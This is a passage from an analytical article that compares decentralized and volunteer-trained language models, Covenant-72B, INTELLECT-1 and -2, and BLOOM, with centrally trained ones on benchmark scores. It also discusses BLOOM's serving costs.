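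Comparing Covenant-72B with K2 is a fairer way to judge scattered hardware. The LLM360 project trained K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens in an ordinary cluster. Covenant-72B scored higher on three of the seven tests, including MMLU (67.1 to 65.5), and K2 scored higher on the other four. The two models learned from different data, so these results don't rule out a loss of quality from training over the internet, but any loss seems to have been small. Lidin and colleagues also report that in small experiments their method did better than a standard one on the same data.

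The results for the chat versions were more varied. Covenant-72B's chat version followed precise instructions better than K2's, scoring 64.7 to 45.5 on IFEval, but did worse on school mathematics problems, scoring 63.9 to 79.0. Both models were post-trained centrally, so these differences reflect the choice of post-training examples more than the peers' contribution.

Prime Intellect's models had more modest results. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU in the company's own tests, with five worked examples. LLaMA-13B, a slightly larger Meta model from 2023 trained on the same number of tokens, scored 46.9. INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B by 2.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 0.1 points on the 2025 AIME. It scored 1.9 points lower than QwQ-32B on IFEval, probably because Prime Intellect had trained it only on mathematics and programming.

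Neither BLOOM nor Covenant-72B comes close to the best open-weight models of late 2026. Covenant-72B was already behind when it was released. Its chat version scored 26.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, whereas DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released more than a year earlier, had scored 78.6 per cent on the generally harder AIME problems. DeepSeek had trained its model to reason at length before answering, while Covenant AI had deliberately left examples of such reasoning out of its training data.

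Covenant AI consulted no one about its data and still fell behind, which suggests that budgets and training methods explain most of BLOOM's gap as well. The best measurement of how much BigScience's priorities lowered performance comes from its architecture group, whose small multilingual model scored about three points lower on English tasks than an English-only one. Participation explains only part of that drop, because the organizers had wanted several languages from the beginning. A larger model might also have lost less.

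BLOOM's size also made it expensive to run. Luccioni and colleagues ran it for users on 16 A100 GPUs, which would cost more than $1,000 a day at $2.77 per GPU-hour. About three quarters of the electricity was used to keep the model in memory, ready for the next request. Few of the volunteers who had worked on its smaller languages could have afforded to run it themselves.
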